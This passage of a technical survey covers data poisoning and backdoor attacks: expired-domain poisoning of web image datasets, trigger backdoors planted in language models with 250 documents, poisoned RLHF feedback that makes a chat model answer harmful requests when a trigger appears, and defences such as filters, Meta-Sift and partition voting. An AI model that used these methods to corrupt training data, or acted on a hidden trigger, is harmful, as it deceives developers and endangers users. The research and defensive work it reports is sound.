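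A person who saw an airplane faintly overlaid on a frog would probably throw the picture out. Carlini notes that this check is cheaper than labelling, since it may take a doctor to diagnose a scan but anyone can see that a picture isn't a scan. An attacker can make the series look more natural with a GAN, as Turner and colleagues did for their frogs and horses, and this version succeeded in nine of ten trials with 1% of the unlabelled data poisoned. Having people inspect every image closely would stop more attacks, but it would cost about as much as labelling them, which would remove the reason to use unlabelled data.

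### Captions copied from web pages

Models such as OpenAI's CLIP learn from pictures and the captions found next to them. One network f turns an image a into a list of numbers, and another network g does the same for a caption b. Contrastive learning raises the similarity ⟨f(a), g(b)⟩ for images and captions that were found together and lowers it for other combinations. To classify a new picture, the developer compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest one.

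In image-caption datasets, the caption acts as the label, and it comes from whoever published the picture. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, point out that no human reviews these datasets before training, so their targeted attack is crude. The attacker pairs the target image with several captions about the class they want, such as "basketball". The model can fit a single false pair by changing how it represents the caption, without changing how it represents the image. Using many different captions makes it easier for the model to change its representation of the image.

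With three poisons among 3 million pairs, 40% of 32 trained models assigned the target to the attacker's class, one of 1,000. With 15 poisons among 15 million pairs, the attack succeeded 20% of the time. For a backdoor, Carlini and Terzis put a small checkerboard patch on 300 different pictures, 0.01% of the smaller set, and the patch then worked about half the time. The backdoor sometimes did not carry over when a developer trained a new classifier on top of the poisoned image network.

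| Targeted attack | What people check | Poisons | Share of the pool | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching (Geiping and colleagues) | Every label | 500 of 50,000 | 1% | 90% |
| Blended series (Carlini) | A few labelled images | 50 of 50,000 | 0.1% | 7 of 8 |
| False captions (Carlini and Terzis) | Nothing | 3 of 3 million | 0.0001% | 40% |

Comparing shares of the training data exaggerates the difference, because the training sets differ in size. The caption attack needs about 170 times fewer poisoned images than gradient matching, although its share is 10,000 times smaller. It needs so few because it is a dirty-label attack, and the model only has to memorise the target. Carlini and Terzis add that contrastive models overfit more than ordinary classifiers do. A 2026 review by Kuniyilh and Machacy, *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, still describes contrastive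 learning as susceptible to poisoning.

### Whether an outsider can place the data

These experiments assume that the attacker's examples reach the pool. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Datasets such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can choose the images that later downloads get from it.

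In 2023, an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60 by buying expired domains. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of every dataset examined, and more of the older ones, because more of their domains had expired. On the day COYO-700M was released, control of 0.1% of its images was already available for under $1,000. To see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

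The buyer of a domain can't change the captions, which are fixed in the list, but can choose domains whose captions already mention the class they want and replace those pictures with the target image. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 replaced images, or 0.00025% of the set. The trained model gave the target the attacker's label 60% of the time, though this figure is rough because it covers only ten classes. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter treat a chosen picture as unsafe, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

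Replacing pictures in this way works even after the labels have been checked. PubFig, a set of celebrity photographs, is also distributed as a list of web addresses, so someone who buys one of the domains can change the photographs it hosts. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought domains hosting about 190 of the 60,000 pictures, but couldn't have chosen which celebrities they showed. PubFig does publish a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short code that changes if the file changes. A developer who compared the codes would notice the replacement, but nearly all the download tools in use ignored them.

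Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because language-model developers train on snapshots that it takes on a predictable schedule. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before a snapshot can stay in it for good. Carlini and colleagues estimated from public edit histories that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles, and into a median of 8.2% across other languages. They made no edits, and they acknowledge that account bans and editing limits would keep an attacker from reaching those figures.

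They also looked for signs that somebody had already bought domains to poison a dataset, and found none. The one suspicious domain in a set of 3.3 million captioned images belonged to a speculator who served advertisements. After they warned the maintainers, six datasets began to publish hashes. Strict checking against hashes would discard many harmless images, though. Of the 2.9 million images from that same set still online, only 1.1 million match their original files, mostly because websites routinely resize and recompress pictures.

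### The 250-document result

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. That token is the label, so whoever writes the text writes both the input and the label. "Clean-label" has no exact meaning here, but the nearest equivalent is a document that a careful reader would accept as worth training on.

Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of a model's training data, for example 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that share. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

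The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a short trigger string and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise.

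Souly and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 already means visibly damaged text. With 250 or 500 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training in models of every size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The backdoor was about equally strong in the largest and smallest models, although 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest and 0.0035% for the smallest.

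A further set of experiments used a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They trained an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters further, from a point halfway through its original training, and again success depended mainly on how many poisons the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model from Meta, so that it would answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. For that experiment, they fitted a formula in which n is the size of the fine-tuning set and β the number of poisons:

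$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.86\; n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

With 20 poisons, the formula gives 61% for a set of 1,000 examples and 49% for a set of 100,000. With 30 poisons, it gives 80% and 76%, so a hundredfold increase in data lowers the figure by only four points. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit the same results.

One suggested explanation is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which makes up for the additional clean text. The rarity of the trigger probably also matters, as it does for text backdoors that use a word like "bb", so the result may not hold for an attacker who wants to change how a model handles common words or topics.

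The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic's summary of the study describes the attacks as "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues did not plant a complex behaviour, such as one that makes an AI agent take a harmful action in particular circumstances, or show that a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. They also simulated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. A hundred examples cut the trigger's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 cut it to almost zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

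### Whether anybody would have read the documents

A person who opened one of the 250 documents would see a normal opening, a strange string and a page of nonsense, and would almost certainly reject it, if only as a broken web page. The attack would be as obvious to a human reviewer as a stop sign labelled "speed limit", so it works only because nobody checks the documents.

At this scale, nobody can read all the data. If a token is about three-quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, reading 260 billion tokens would take about 6,500 working years. Sampling doesn't help much. If an ordinary document has 1,000 tokens, the pool contains 260 million documents, and a person who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

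The labelling objection applies again to fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues poisoned Llama with harmful questions followed by helpful answers, in sets of between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. A company could read 1,000 examples in a few days, and a reader who found an assistant explaining how to commit a crime would have good reason to ask how that example got there. An outside attacker would also find it harder to insert such an example, because companies commission this data from contractors instead of collecting it from the web.

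### The dispute over access

He, Xing and colleagues (2025) question the threat more generally in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*. They argue that most research on poisoning language models assumes the attacker can change the data, while real developers keep their datasets private and clean them thoroughly. For the Llama models, Meta removed unsafe pages, extracted the main text and filtered out low-quality documents using fixed rules and other models. Developers also supervise the people who write instruction and preference data. Even if poison gets through, later training stages use different data and have different goals, so they may dilute or overwrite its effects.

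The argument He and colleagues make about secrecy is weaker for web data than for other training data. An attacker doesn't have to see a private dataset to guess that it includes Wikipedia, or that its builders used a public list of image addresses. He and colleagues partly concede this by naming web crawling as a weak point that deserves study. Souly and colleagues, whose paper came out later the same year, cite an estimate that malicious edits to Wikipedia could make up 0.27% of Dolma, a typical open training set. That is more than a thousand times the share that was enough to poison their largest model, so even a far less successful attacker could place enough text.

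The argument about filtering is stronger. Souly and colleagues mixed their documents directly into the training data without passing them through a filter, and a quality filter should catch pages of random tokens. Fluent text that switches language halfway would be harder to filter out. Filters can fail more seriously on text that another model wrote. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that filtering out individual examples did not remove a planted bias.

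The evidence on dilution is mixed. Souly and colleagues review earlier work in which backdoors that produce gibberish outlasted later training, but backdoors that unlock harmful answers mostly didn't. In another experiment, backdoors lasted better in larger models, although the researchers had planted them after pretraining. The Decoder's report on the 250-document study took a position between the two papers, saying that attackers still have to get into the training data and their changes still have to survive the defences that follow. Nobody has yet published a test of the whole path, from a public web page through a company's filters and safety training to a working backdoor in a finished assistant.

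### When the annotator is the attacker

Hiring people to judge the data doesn't help if one of them is the attacker. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to make chat models helpful and harmless. An annotator writes a request, sees two answers from the model, and picks the better one. The developer trains a reward model to predict these choices, then trains the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

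The dishonest annotator writes a harmful request, adds a secret trigger word, and picks the more harmful answer. The reward model learns by lowering

$$L = \log\bigl(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}}\bigr)$$

where each r is its score for an answer. Suppose it now gives the safe answer 1 and the harmful answer 0. If an honest annotator picks the safe answer, the loss is 0.31. If the attacker picks the harmful one, the loss is 1.31, and the model has to change. The trigger is the only thing that separates the attacker's requests from honest ones, so the reward model learns to reverse its preference when the trigger is there.

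Rando and Tramèr simulated this by altering conversations in a public dataset from Anthropic, and measured how often the reward model preferred the safe answer when the request contained the trigger:

| Share of conversations poisoned | Reward model prefers the safe answer | Backdoor in the final chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | No |
| 0.5% (212 conversations) | 43% | No |
| 5% (about 2,100) | 28% | Yes |
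| 10% (4,253) | 27% | Yes, stronger |

The reward model is easy to corrupt, but corrupting the chat model takes about ten times as much poisoned data. In the last stage of training, the attacker can no longer choose between answers, so the attack depends on how often the trigger appears in the requests. The chat model trains on the same requests that the annotators wrote, so at a poisoning rate of 0.5% only one request in 200 contains the trigger. A backdoor that covered only requests about murder worked at 3%. The general backdoor also worked at 3%, though less strongly, when the last stage ran twice as long. The general backdoor worked on harmful topics that the attacker had never written about, and the model still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

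Rando and Tramèr call poisoning 5% of the data likely impractical. Whether it is depends on the number of annotators, since 20 people sharing the work equally would each supply 5%. Unlike Souly and colleagues, they suspect that the share of poisoned examples matters more than the number, but they never varied the dataset's size, so they can't tell which one matters.

The attack also assumes that nobody checks the annotator's work. In its dataset, the same person wrote the request and ranked the answers. If a second person did the ranking, they would pick the safe answer, and the conversation would teach the model to ignore the trigger, just as a correctly labelled stop sign with a yellow square teaches a classifier to ignore the square. Checking the choices afterwards is less reliable, because annotators often disagree about which answer is better and an odd choice may be honest. Searching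 for harmful requests doesn't help either, since the dataset exists to collect them. Developers who train on the ratings of ordinary chat users know even less about who is judging.

### Owners who poison their own work

Some people alter their own pictures or pages because they don't want companies to train on them. *Nightshade* (2023) introduced a method for poisoning models that make pictures from text. Each attack targets a particular prompt, so it might spoil what a model draws when somebody asks for a dog. The alterations are subtle, so a true caption stays true. According to the paper, the method could encourage developers and the owners of pictures to negotiate licences. Its experiments show that the attack is feasible, but not that artists have damaged a company's model by publishing altered pictures.

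Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, is more hostile. Its website calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says the project wants "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). The project asks website owners to hide links in their pages that lead AI companies' crawlers to a practically endless supply of bad data. A member told the technology site *The Register* that the data is code with logical errors and other bugs, and that people behind the project work for large American AI companies.

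Landymore reports no effect on any model, and notes that it is unclear how many sites will take part or how easily companies will filter the data out. The 250-document result is little help in predicting the outcome, because it concerns a rare trigger that nothing else in the pool contradicts. Poison Fountain is meant to make models worse at programming in general, and all the working code on the web contradicts its faulty code. That is availability poisoning, which probably requires a substantial share of the data, and a developer who spots the source can remove all of it at once.

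AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers devoted to data poisoning. It also reports that such groups got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to repeat the false claim that President Donald Trump had died of rabies. But search summaries usually draw on pages that the system fetches when somebody asks a question, so the episode doesn't show that any model learned the claim in training.

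## Defences for a pool whose labels all look right

Many automatic filters, including the one Turner and colleagues ran against BadNets poisons, rely on wrong labels, so they have little to detect when poisons are labelled correctly. Narcissus poisons could even rank among the cleanest images in the pool, because a network classifies them as birds more strongly than it does ordinary bird images. The developer therefore has to look for some other difference between poisons and clean examples, and each defence assumes a particular one.

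### Why a defence needs an assumption

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no defence can work without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in the ImageNet training set and kept the correct labels. Networks trained on the result were more likely to classify a picture of something else as a cat if a hat was added to it. Hats also appear in real photographs, so neither the labels nor the presence of hats reveals the attack.

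Some triggers exist without any attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet network classify it as "tennis ball", and Khaddaj and colleagues cite a finding that deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 networks. In each case a pattern in the pool goes together with a class, and the data alone are not enough to tell whether someone planted it. A filter can separate planted patterns from natural ones only if its designer adds information about how natural images look or how attackers behave. Statisticians can remove outliers from simpler data by assuming, for example, that the clean values follow a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable formula for photographs.

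The argument rules out a detector that works on every possible trigger. It leaves room for detectors that catch the triggers attackers commonly use, since a one-pixel checkerboard is much rarer in photographs than a hat. Khaddaj and colleagues sorted existing defences by the assumption behind them and added a new one:

| Assumption | Defences that rely on it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons lie apart from clean examples in feature space | Spectral signatures, activation clustering | The attacker makes the poisons' features blend in |
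| The trigger has a certain form, such as being small | Neural Cleanse | The trigger is an object, such as a hat |
| Training on poisons doesn't improve accuracy on clean examples | Inverse self-paced learning | The poisons are real birds labelled "bird" |
| Patterns that occur in many examples are enough for good accuracy | Splitting the pool and taking a vote | Accuracy depends on rare patterns |
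| The trigger is the strongest pattern in the pool | The method of Khaddaj and colleagues | A natural pattern is stronger |

### Outliers in feature space

To look for poisons in feature space, a developer trains a network on the suspect pool and computes the features of every image in one class. Activation clustering divides these images into two groups and treats a group as suspicious if, for instance, it is much smaller than the other. The spectral signatures method, which Tran, Li and Mądry published in 2018, finds the direction v in which the images of the class differ most from one another. It then scores each image by how far it lies from the class average μ in that direction:

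$$\text{score}(x) = \langle f(x) - \mu,\ v\rangle^2$$

The developer deletes the images with the highest scores and trains again.

This works only if the poisons are the largest source of variation within the class. If a share p of the class is poisoned and the poisons' features lie a distance d from those of the clean images, the poisons add p(1 − p)d² to the variance in that direction. Suppose clean images of birds have a variance of 1 in that direction and 3 in another, perhaps the one that separates flying from perched birds. With p = 5% and d = 10, the poisons add 4.75, which raises the variance in their direction to 5.75, and the method finds them. Five poisons in a class of 5,000 add only 0.1, so the method ranks the images by whether the birds are flying. An attack that needs fewer poisons is therefore harder to detect this way.

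A nearest-neighbour filter compares each image's label with the labels of the images closest to it in feature space. It works well against feature collision, which places a correctly labelled image among images of another class. In the two-feature frog and airplane example, the poison at (10, 3) is correctly labelled "frog", but two of its three nearest neighbours are airplanes, so the filter removes it.

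De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) point out in *Have You Poisoned My Data?* that these filters can miss poisons made by gradient matching, which need not lie near the target. The filters also have trouble with large numbers of poisons, because the poisons become one another's neighbours. Their own filter, for transfer learning, uses the whole depth of the downloaded network instead of its last layer. It records the mean and variance of each image's signals at every normalisation layer (a layer that rescales the signals passing through it), computes the same summary for each class, and deletes any image whose summary is closest to a class other than its own. They reason that a poison has to move towards the target's class somewhere in the network to work. They report that the poisons their filter missed were mostly harmless ones that had failed to move the boundary. The method requires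 a feature extractor trained to resist small changes.

Khaddaj and colleagues take a different approach, based on the strength of a pattern. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on examples that contain the pattern when k such examples are in the training data. The strength is the gain from one more:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

A feature is strong at k if, when k training examples contain it, adding one more greatly changes how the model responds to it. For example, one more photograph of a rare dog breed helps a lot with that breed, while one more photograph containing grass changes almost nothing. A successful trigger must be strong for some value of k, because the model doesn't respond to it when k is zero and responds reliably once all the poisons are present.

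To estimate strengths without knowing the pattern, they trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They used the results to fit a formula that predicts how well a network does on an image, given which other images it trained on. They then searched for groups of images that most improve one another's results, and deleted the 10% of images that appeared most often in such groups.

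The table shows accuracy on test images with the trigger in four of the eight experiments, at the poisoning rates given in the column headings. An undamaged network scores about 87%, and a score of 10% would mean the attack always works.

| Defence | Wrong labels, 1.5% | Wrong labels, 5% | Correct labels, hard-to-classify poisons, 5% | Correct labels, trigger only, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 12.9% | 41.9% | 52.1% |
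| Activation clustering | 19.7% | 12.9% | 51.1% | 56.8% |
| Spectral signatures | 31.0% | 13.6% | 85.6% | 71.9% |
| Inverse self-paced learning | 86.2% | 85.8% | 86.1% | 71.3% |
| Strongest pattern | 85.1% | 83.1% | 84.8% | 84.7% |

Spectral signatures worked better against correctly labelled poisons than against mislabelled ones, perhaps because the clean-label attacks were already weaker and removing some of their poisons was enough to stop them. Inverse self-paced learning, which keeps groups of examples that improve accuracy on one another, did worse only in the last column. The poisons there are ordinary pictures with a trigger added, so training on them does improve accuracy on clean images. The search for the strongest pattern stayed effective in all four columns, but few developers have the compute for 100,000 training runs to clean one pool.

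Attackers who know about filters in feature space can get around them. Khaddaj and colleagues cite an attack designed to remove the separation between poisoned and clean features. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that makes a different faint trigger for each image by altering the image so that a clean network's output moves towards the attacker's class. The paper reports that the attack, which has versions with wrong labels and with correct labels, evades a variety of classical defences.

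### Changing how the model trains

A developer can also leave the poisons in the pool and weaken them during training with data augmentation stronger than the usual crops and mirror images. In one form, the training program pastes a rectangle from one image over part of another and mixes the labels in proportion. If a piece of a truck image covers a quarter of a frog image, the label becomes 75% frog and 25% truck. This pasting disrupts pixel changes that the attacker calculated for the whole image. It can also move a trigger from the corner of a poisoned bird image onto a truck image. The mixed image is labelled mostly "truck", which weakens the link between the trigger and the attacker's class.

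Augmentation works as a defence when poisons are more fragile than clean images, but an attacker who knows about it can make them less fragile. Geiping and colleagues made their poisons more robust to ordinary crops and flips by simulating these transformations while crafting the images.

Adversarial training rests on the assumption that poisons differ from honest images only by small changes. At each step, the developer finds the change within a limit ε that most confuses the current model, and trains on the altered image with its original label:

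$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ L(x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i,\, \theta)$$

Adversarial training teaches the network to give the same answer for every image within a set pixel distance of a training image. A frog image that has been changed by 8 levels per pixel to move it towards an airplane's features should then still have a frog's features. The training protects less against Narcissus, because the attacker can show the trigger at three times its training strength, which is outside the limit. It offers little protection against a hat or sunglasses used as a trigger, since no small pixel change turns a bare face into one with glasses. It also takes several times as much computation as ordinary training and usually lowers accuracy on clean images somewhat.

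### The trusted set and how to find one

Many other defences start from a trusted set, and their published results normally assume that it is perfectly clean. Zeng and colleagues tested in *META-SIFT* what happens when a few poisons get into it. They used BadNets and random label errors, and chose popular or leading defences:

| Defence and measure | Result with a clean trusted set | Poisons let in | Result afterwards |
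|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, share of poisons caught | 99.95% | 1 of 100 | 3.11% |
| MNTD, score for recognising poisoned models (guessing gives 50%) | 99.92% | 10 of 1,000 | 62.78% |
| Neural Cleanse, attack success after repair | 18.83% | 30 of 1,000 | 62.67% |
| I-BAU, attack success after repair | 12.58% | 8 of 1,000 | 81.82% |
| MW-Net, accuracy when 20% of labels are wrong | 91.18% | 20 of 100 | 81.84% |

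The frequency detector learns what clean images look like from the trusted set, so a single poison there can probably teach it to accept the trigger. The detector then caught fewer than half of the poisons, which is worse than random guessing. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU try to remove the backdoor from a finished model by training it further on trusted images, but poisons among those images teach the model the backdoor again. Without any repair, the attack succeeded 97.4% of the time.

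Since professional reviewers barely beat guessing on correctly labelled poisons, the developer can't rely on people to assemble the clean set. Zeng and colleagues also tried five automatic rankings on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the dog class poisoned, taking the 100 dog images that each ranked as cleanest. A random pick would contain about 90 clean images. Against Narcissus, a ranking based on spectral signatures picked 94 clean images, and a ranking by loss early in training picked 82. A third method ranked images by their distance from a typical dog reconstructed from the trained network, and all 100 of its choices were poisons. This makes sense, because Narcissus pushes each picture towards the middle of its class.

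Their own method, Meta-Sift, assumes that a model trained on clean data does badly on poisoned data. It looks for a way to divide the pool D into a part B for training and a remainder on which the resulting model has the highest possible loss:

$$\max_{B}\ \sum_{z\in D\setminus B} L(\theta^*(B),\, z) \qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta^*(B)=\arg\min_\theta \sum_{z\in B} L(\theta, z)$$

B must contain at least half the pool, with the same number of images from each class. If fewer than half the images are poisoned, the best split should leave the poisoned ones outside B.

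Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and improves the weights gradually:

1. The program trains a model for one pass through the whole pool, with every weight at 1.
2. For each batch of images, it takes a trial training step with the current weights.
3. It adjusts a small second network, which turns an image's loss into a weight, in the direction that gives a better split.
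4. It takes the real training step with the new weights, and moves to the next batch until it has seen the pool once more.
5. It repeats all of this five times with different random choices, scores randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of each image, and averages the weights.

Meta-Sift takes the images with the highest weights in each class as the trusted set. On CIFAR-10, the 1,000 images it chose contained no poisons in any of twelve attacks, three of which (the hard-to-classify poisons, Narcissus and feature collision) used correct labels. It took about 500 seconds, compared with more than 5,400 for ranking methods that first need a fully trained network. It also chose clean sets from three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. With a set chosen this way, I-BAU reduced the success rate of a BadNets attack to 10.65%, compared with 96.55% with a set picked at random from the poisoned pool.

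The reasoning behind the split is less convincing when the labels are correct, because a model trained on clean birds should still recognise a bird with a faint pattern on it. The results partly reflect this. On traffic signs, Meta-Sift could pick about 4,000 clean images when the attack changed only labels, but about 2,000 against Narcissus before poisons began to appear. Those 2,000 images are 5% of the pool, enough for most defences that need a trusted set but too few to train a good model on directly.

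Zeng and colleagues also tested Meta-Sift against attackers who knew the method and the whole pool. They altered the poisons to minimise their loss on a clean model and, in a separate test, to get high weights from Meta-Sift's own trained networks. They ran both tests with label-flipping, Narcissus and BadNets attacks, and the 1,000 images Meta-Sift chose were clean every time. The developer trains new networks on the altered pool, so poisons tuned to the old ones lose their advantage. But Zeng and colleagues designed Meta-Sift themselves, and they say it is an open question whether a better attack exists. An attacker could also break the assumption that poisons are a minority of the class. On CIFAR-10 that would take more than 2,500 images, but ImageNet's classes are small enough that some of the gradient-matching experiments did poison most of a class.

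### Detectors that examine the finished model

A company that buys or downloads a trained model may never see the pool. Detectors for this case typically search, for each class, for an input or small pattern that maximises the model's score for that class. If one class reaches a much higher score than the others, it is probably the attacker's target.

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, identify two weaknesses in backdoor detectors. A backdoor built from few poisons gives only a weak signal, and some classes without a backdoor respond strongly because they are easy to recognise. The paper's method learns each class's ordinary features from ten clean images and penalises the detector's search for using them. Classes without a backdoor then respond only weakly, while the attacker's class still responds to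 the trigger.

The test used a new attack that mixes wrong and correct labels. The attacker adds the trigger to images of a source class and labels them as the attacker's class, then adds it to an equal number of images from other classes and keeps their labels. The correctly labelled images teach the model that the trigger matters only on the source class. This makes it much less effective to search for a single pattern that pushes images of every class into the attacker's class. A labelling check would catch the mislabelled half, so this attack is suited to cases where the developer doesn't check labels.

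The table gives the share of correct verdicts on CIFAR-10, where a correct verdict on a poisoned model must also name the attacker's class. Wrong-label BadNets poisons made up 0.1% of the pool, and the mixed attack added another 0.1% with correct labels:

| Detector | Clean models | BadNets, wrong labels | BadNets, mixed labels | Hard-to-classify poisons, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72% | 94% | 48% | 0% |
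| UNICORN | 52% | 80% | 56% | 74% |
| MMBD | 86% | 66% | 40% | 30% |
| MMBD with class features suppressed | 96% | 96% | 70% | 76% |

Each figure comes from 50 runs on ten models. UNICORN's 74% means little, since it also flagged 48% of clean models as poisoned. The improved detector is clearly the best of the four, but it still misses or misidentifies about a quarter of the backdoors planted with correct labels. Its designers also tested it against an informed attacker who used crops of a dog's face as the trigger and "dog" as their class, so that trigger and class features overlapped. The detector was right at least 90% of the time at every trigger strength, though these poisoned examples had wrong labels.

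Newer detectors for models that describe images in words still concentrate on wrong labels. *HalluProbe*, by Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), gives a model noisy pictures and amplifies its tendency to mention things that aren't there. A clean model's mistakes vary, but one with a backdoor for "dog" reports dogs on ski slopes and tennis courts. Across three models and six attacks, the detector's accuracy ranged from 87.5% to 97.9%. Guo and colleagues focused on attacks that change labels, although they had published a clean-label attack on such models the same year. The signal comes from poisoned captions that repeat the attacker's word. An attacker who alters pictures of real dogs adds no extra mentions of dogs, so the signal could well be weaker.

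### Splitting the pool and taking a vote

Voting relies only on there being few poisons, so it doesn't need to recognise them. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, use the same kind of vote as Blum and colleagues, with one neural network for each of k parts of the pool, but they split the pool by a fixed rule instead of at random. They add up an image's pixel values, divide by k, and use the remainder as the number of its part. With 250 parts, an image whose pixels sum to 391,207 goes to part 207. Because an image's part depends only on the image itself, adding a poison doesn't move any other image, and so it can affect at most one of the 250 models.

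Suppose 150 models classify a test image as an airplane and 100 as a frog. One poison can at worst turn one airplane vote into a frog vote, which makes it 149 to 101 and closes the gap by two. After 25 poisons, each in a different part, the vote is 125 to 125. Ties go to the class that comes first in the list, and in CIFAR-10 "airplane" precedes "frog", so the answer is still "airplane". If the 150 votes were for "frog", the attacker would win the tie, and the guarantee would cover only 24 poisons. In general, with n_c votes for the winning class c, the number of tolerated poisons is

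$$\bar\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c'\ne c}\bigl(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\bigr)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where the last term adds one vote to any rival that comes earlier in the list.

Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because the original leaves one part and the altered copy may land in another. The 25 changes therefore cover 25 added images but only 12 altered ones. Most clean-label experiments alter images, so the figure of 12 applies to them.

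The guarantee holds for any poison, with any label, and for an attacker who knows the rule and picks the part each poison lands in. It also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes, provided the trigger doesn't already fool models trained on clean data. The price is accuracy, because each model sees so little data:

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated for at least half of test images |
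|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |

A lead of 50 votes among 250 models is far from typical, since half the CIFAR-10 test images tolerate five changes or fewer. An ordinary network reaches about 95% accuracy, but a vote among 1,000 models is right on only 44.5% of images. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute such losses to useful patterns that occur in only a few images, which most models never see when the training data is split among them.

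The one-poison version of the checkerboard attack makes fewer than nine changes, but most attacks on CIFAR-10 use between 20 and 500 poisons. Attackers can also choose targets on which the vote is close. A much stronger version by Levine and Feizi tolerates 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 with 89% accuracy. In that version, every model learns general features from all the images, and only the labels are divided among the parts. It protects against an attacker who can change labels but not images, which is the reverse of a clean-label attacker.

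Later variants, such as training each model on a random sample of the pool, keep the same trade-off. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests it may be unavoidable. It conjectures that if even the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get an input right, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisons in a pool of N. Voting comes within a constant factor of that limit, so if the conjecture holds, large gains must come from learners that need fewer examples. A competing method from Weber and colleagues certifies only against clean-label attacks, but Levine and Feizi report that its best guarantee, on 13,007 images of digits, allowed a total change equal to about two pixels across the entire training set.

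### Exact certificates for very small models

A developer who wants a guarantee for one ordinary model, without a vote, has to bound what poisons can do to its training run. Earlier methods of this kind overestimate the damage at each training step, and the errors accumulate. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, avoid this by writing the whole run as a single problem:

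$$\max_{\tilde D\,\in\,\mathcal{T}(D)} J(\tilde\theta) \qquad\text{with}\qquad \tilde\theta = M(\tilde D)$$

T(D) contains every pool the attacker could produce from D, M is the training procedure, and J measures the attacker's success, for example by counting test errors. A yes-or-no variable for each example records whether the attacker changed it, and further constraints describe every training step. A general-purpose solver then finds the most damaging attack and proves that no other allowed attack does more damage. The attacker in this problem knows everything about the training, including the random starting values.

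Sosnin and colleagues certified models with a single linear layer, on pools of 80, 100 and 320 examples with at most ten input features each. Given an hour per problem, the solver could prove the worst case on the pool of 100 only when the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five examples out of 100, and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. With six or more flips, the solver still returned a valid limit on the damage, but that limit may have been pessimistic. The earlier methods could not guarantee any accuracy on these pools.

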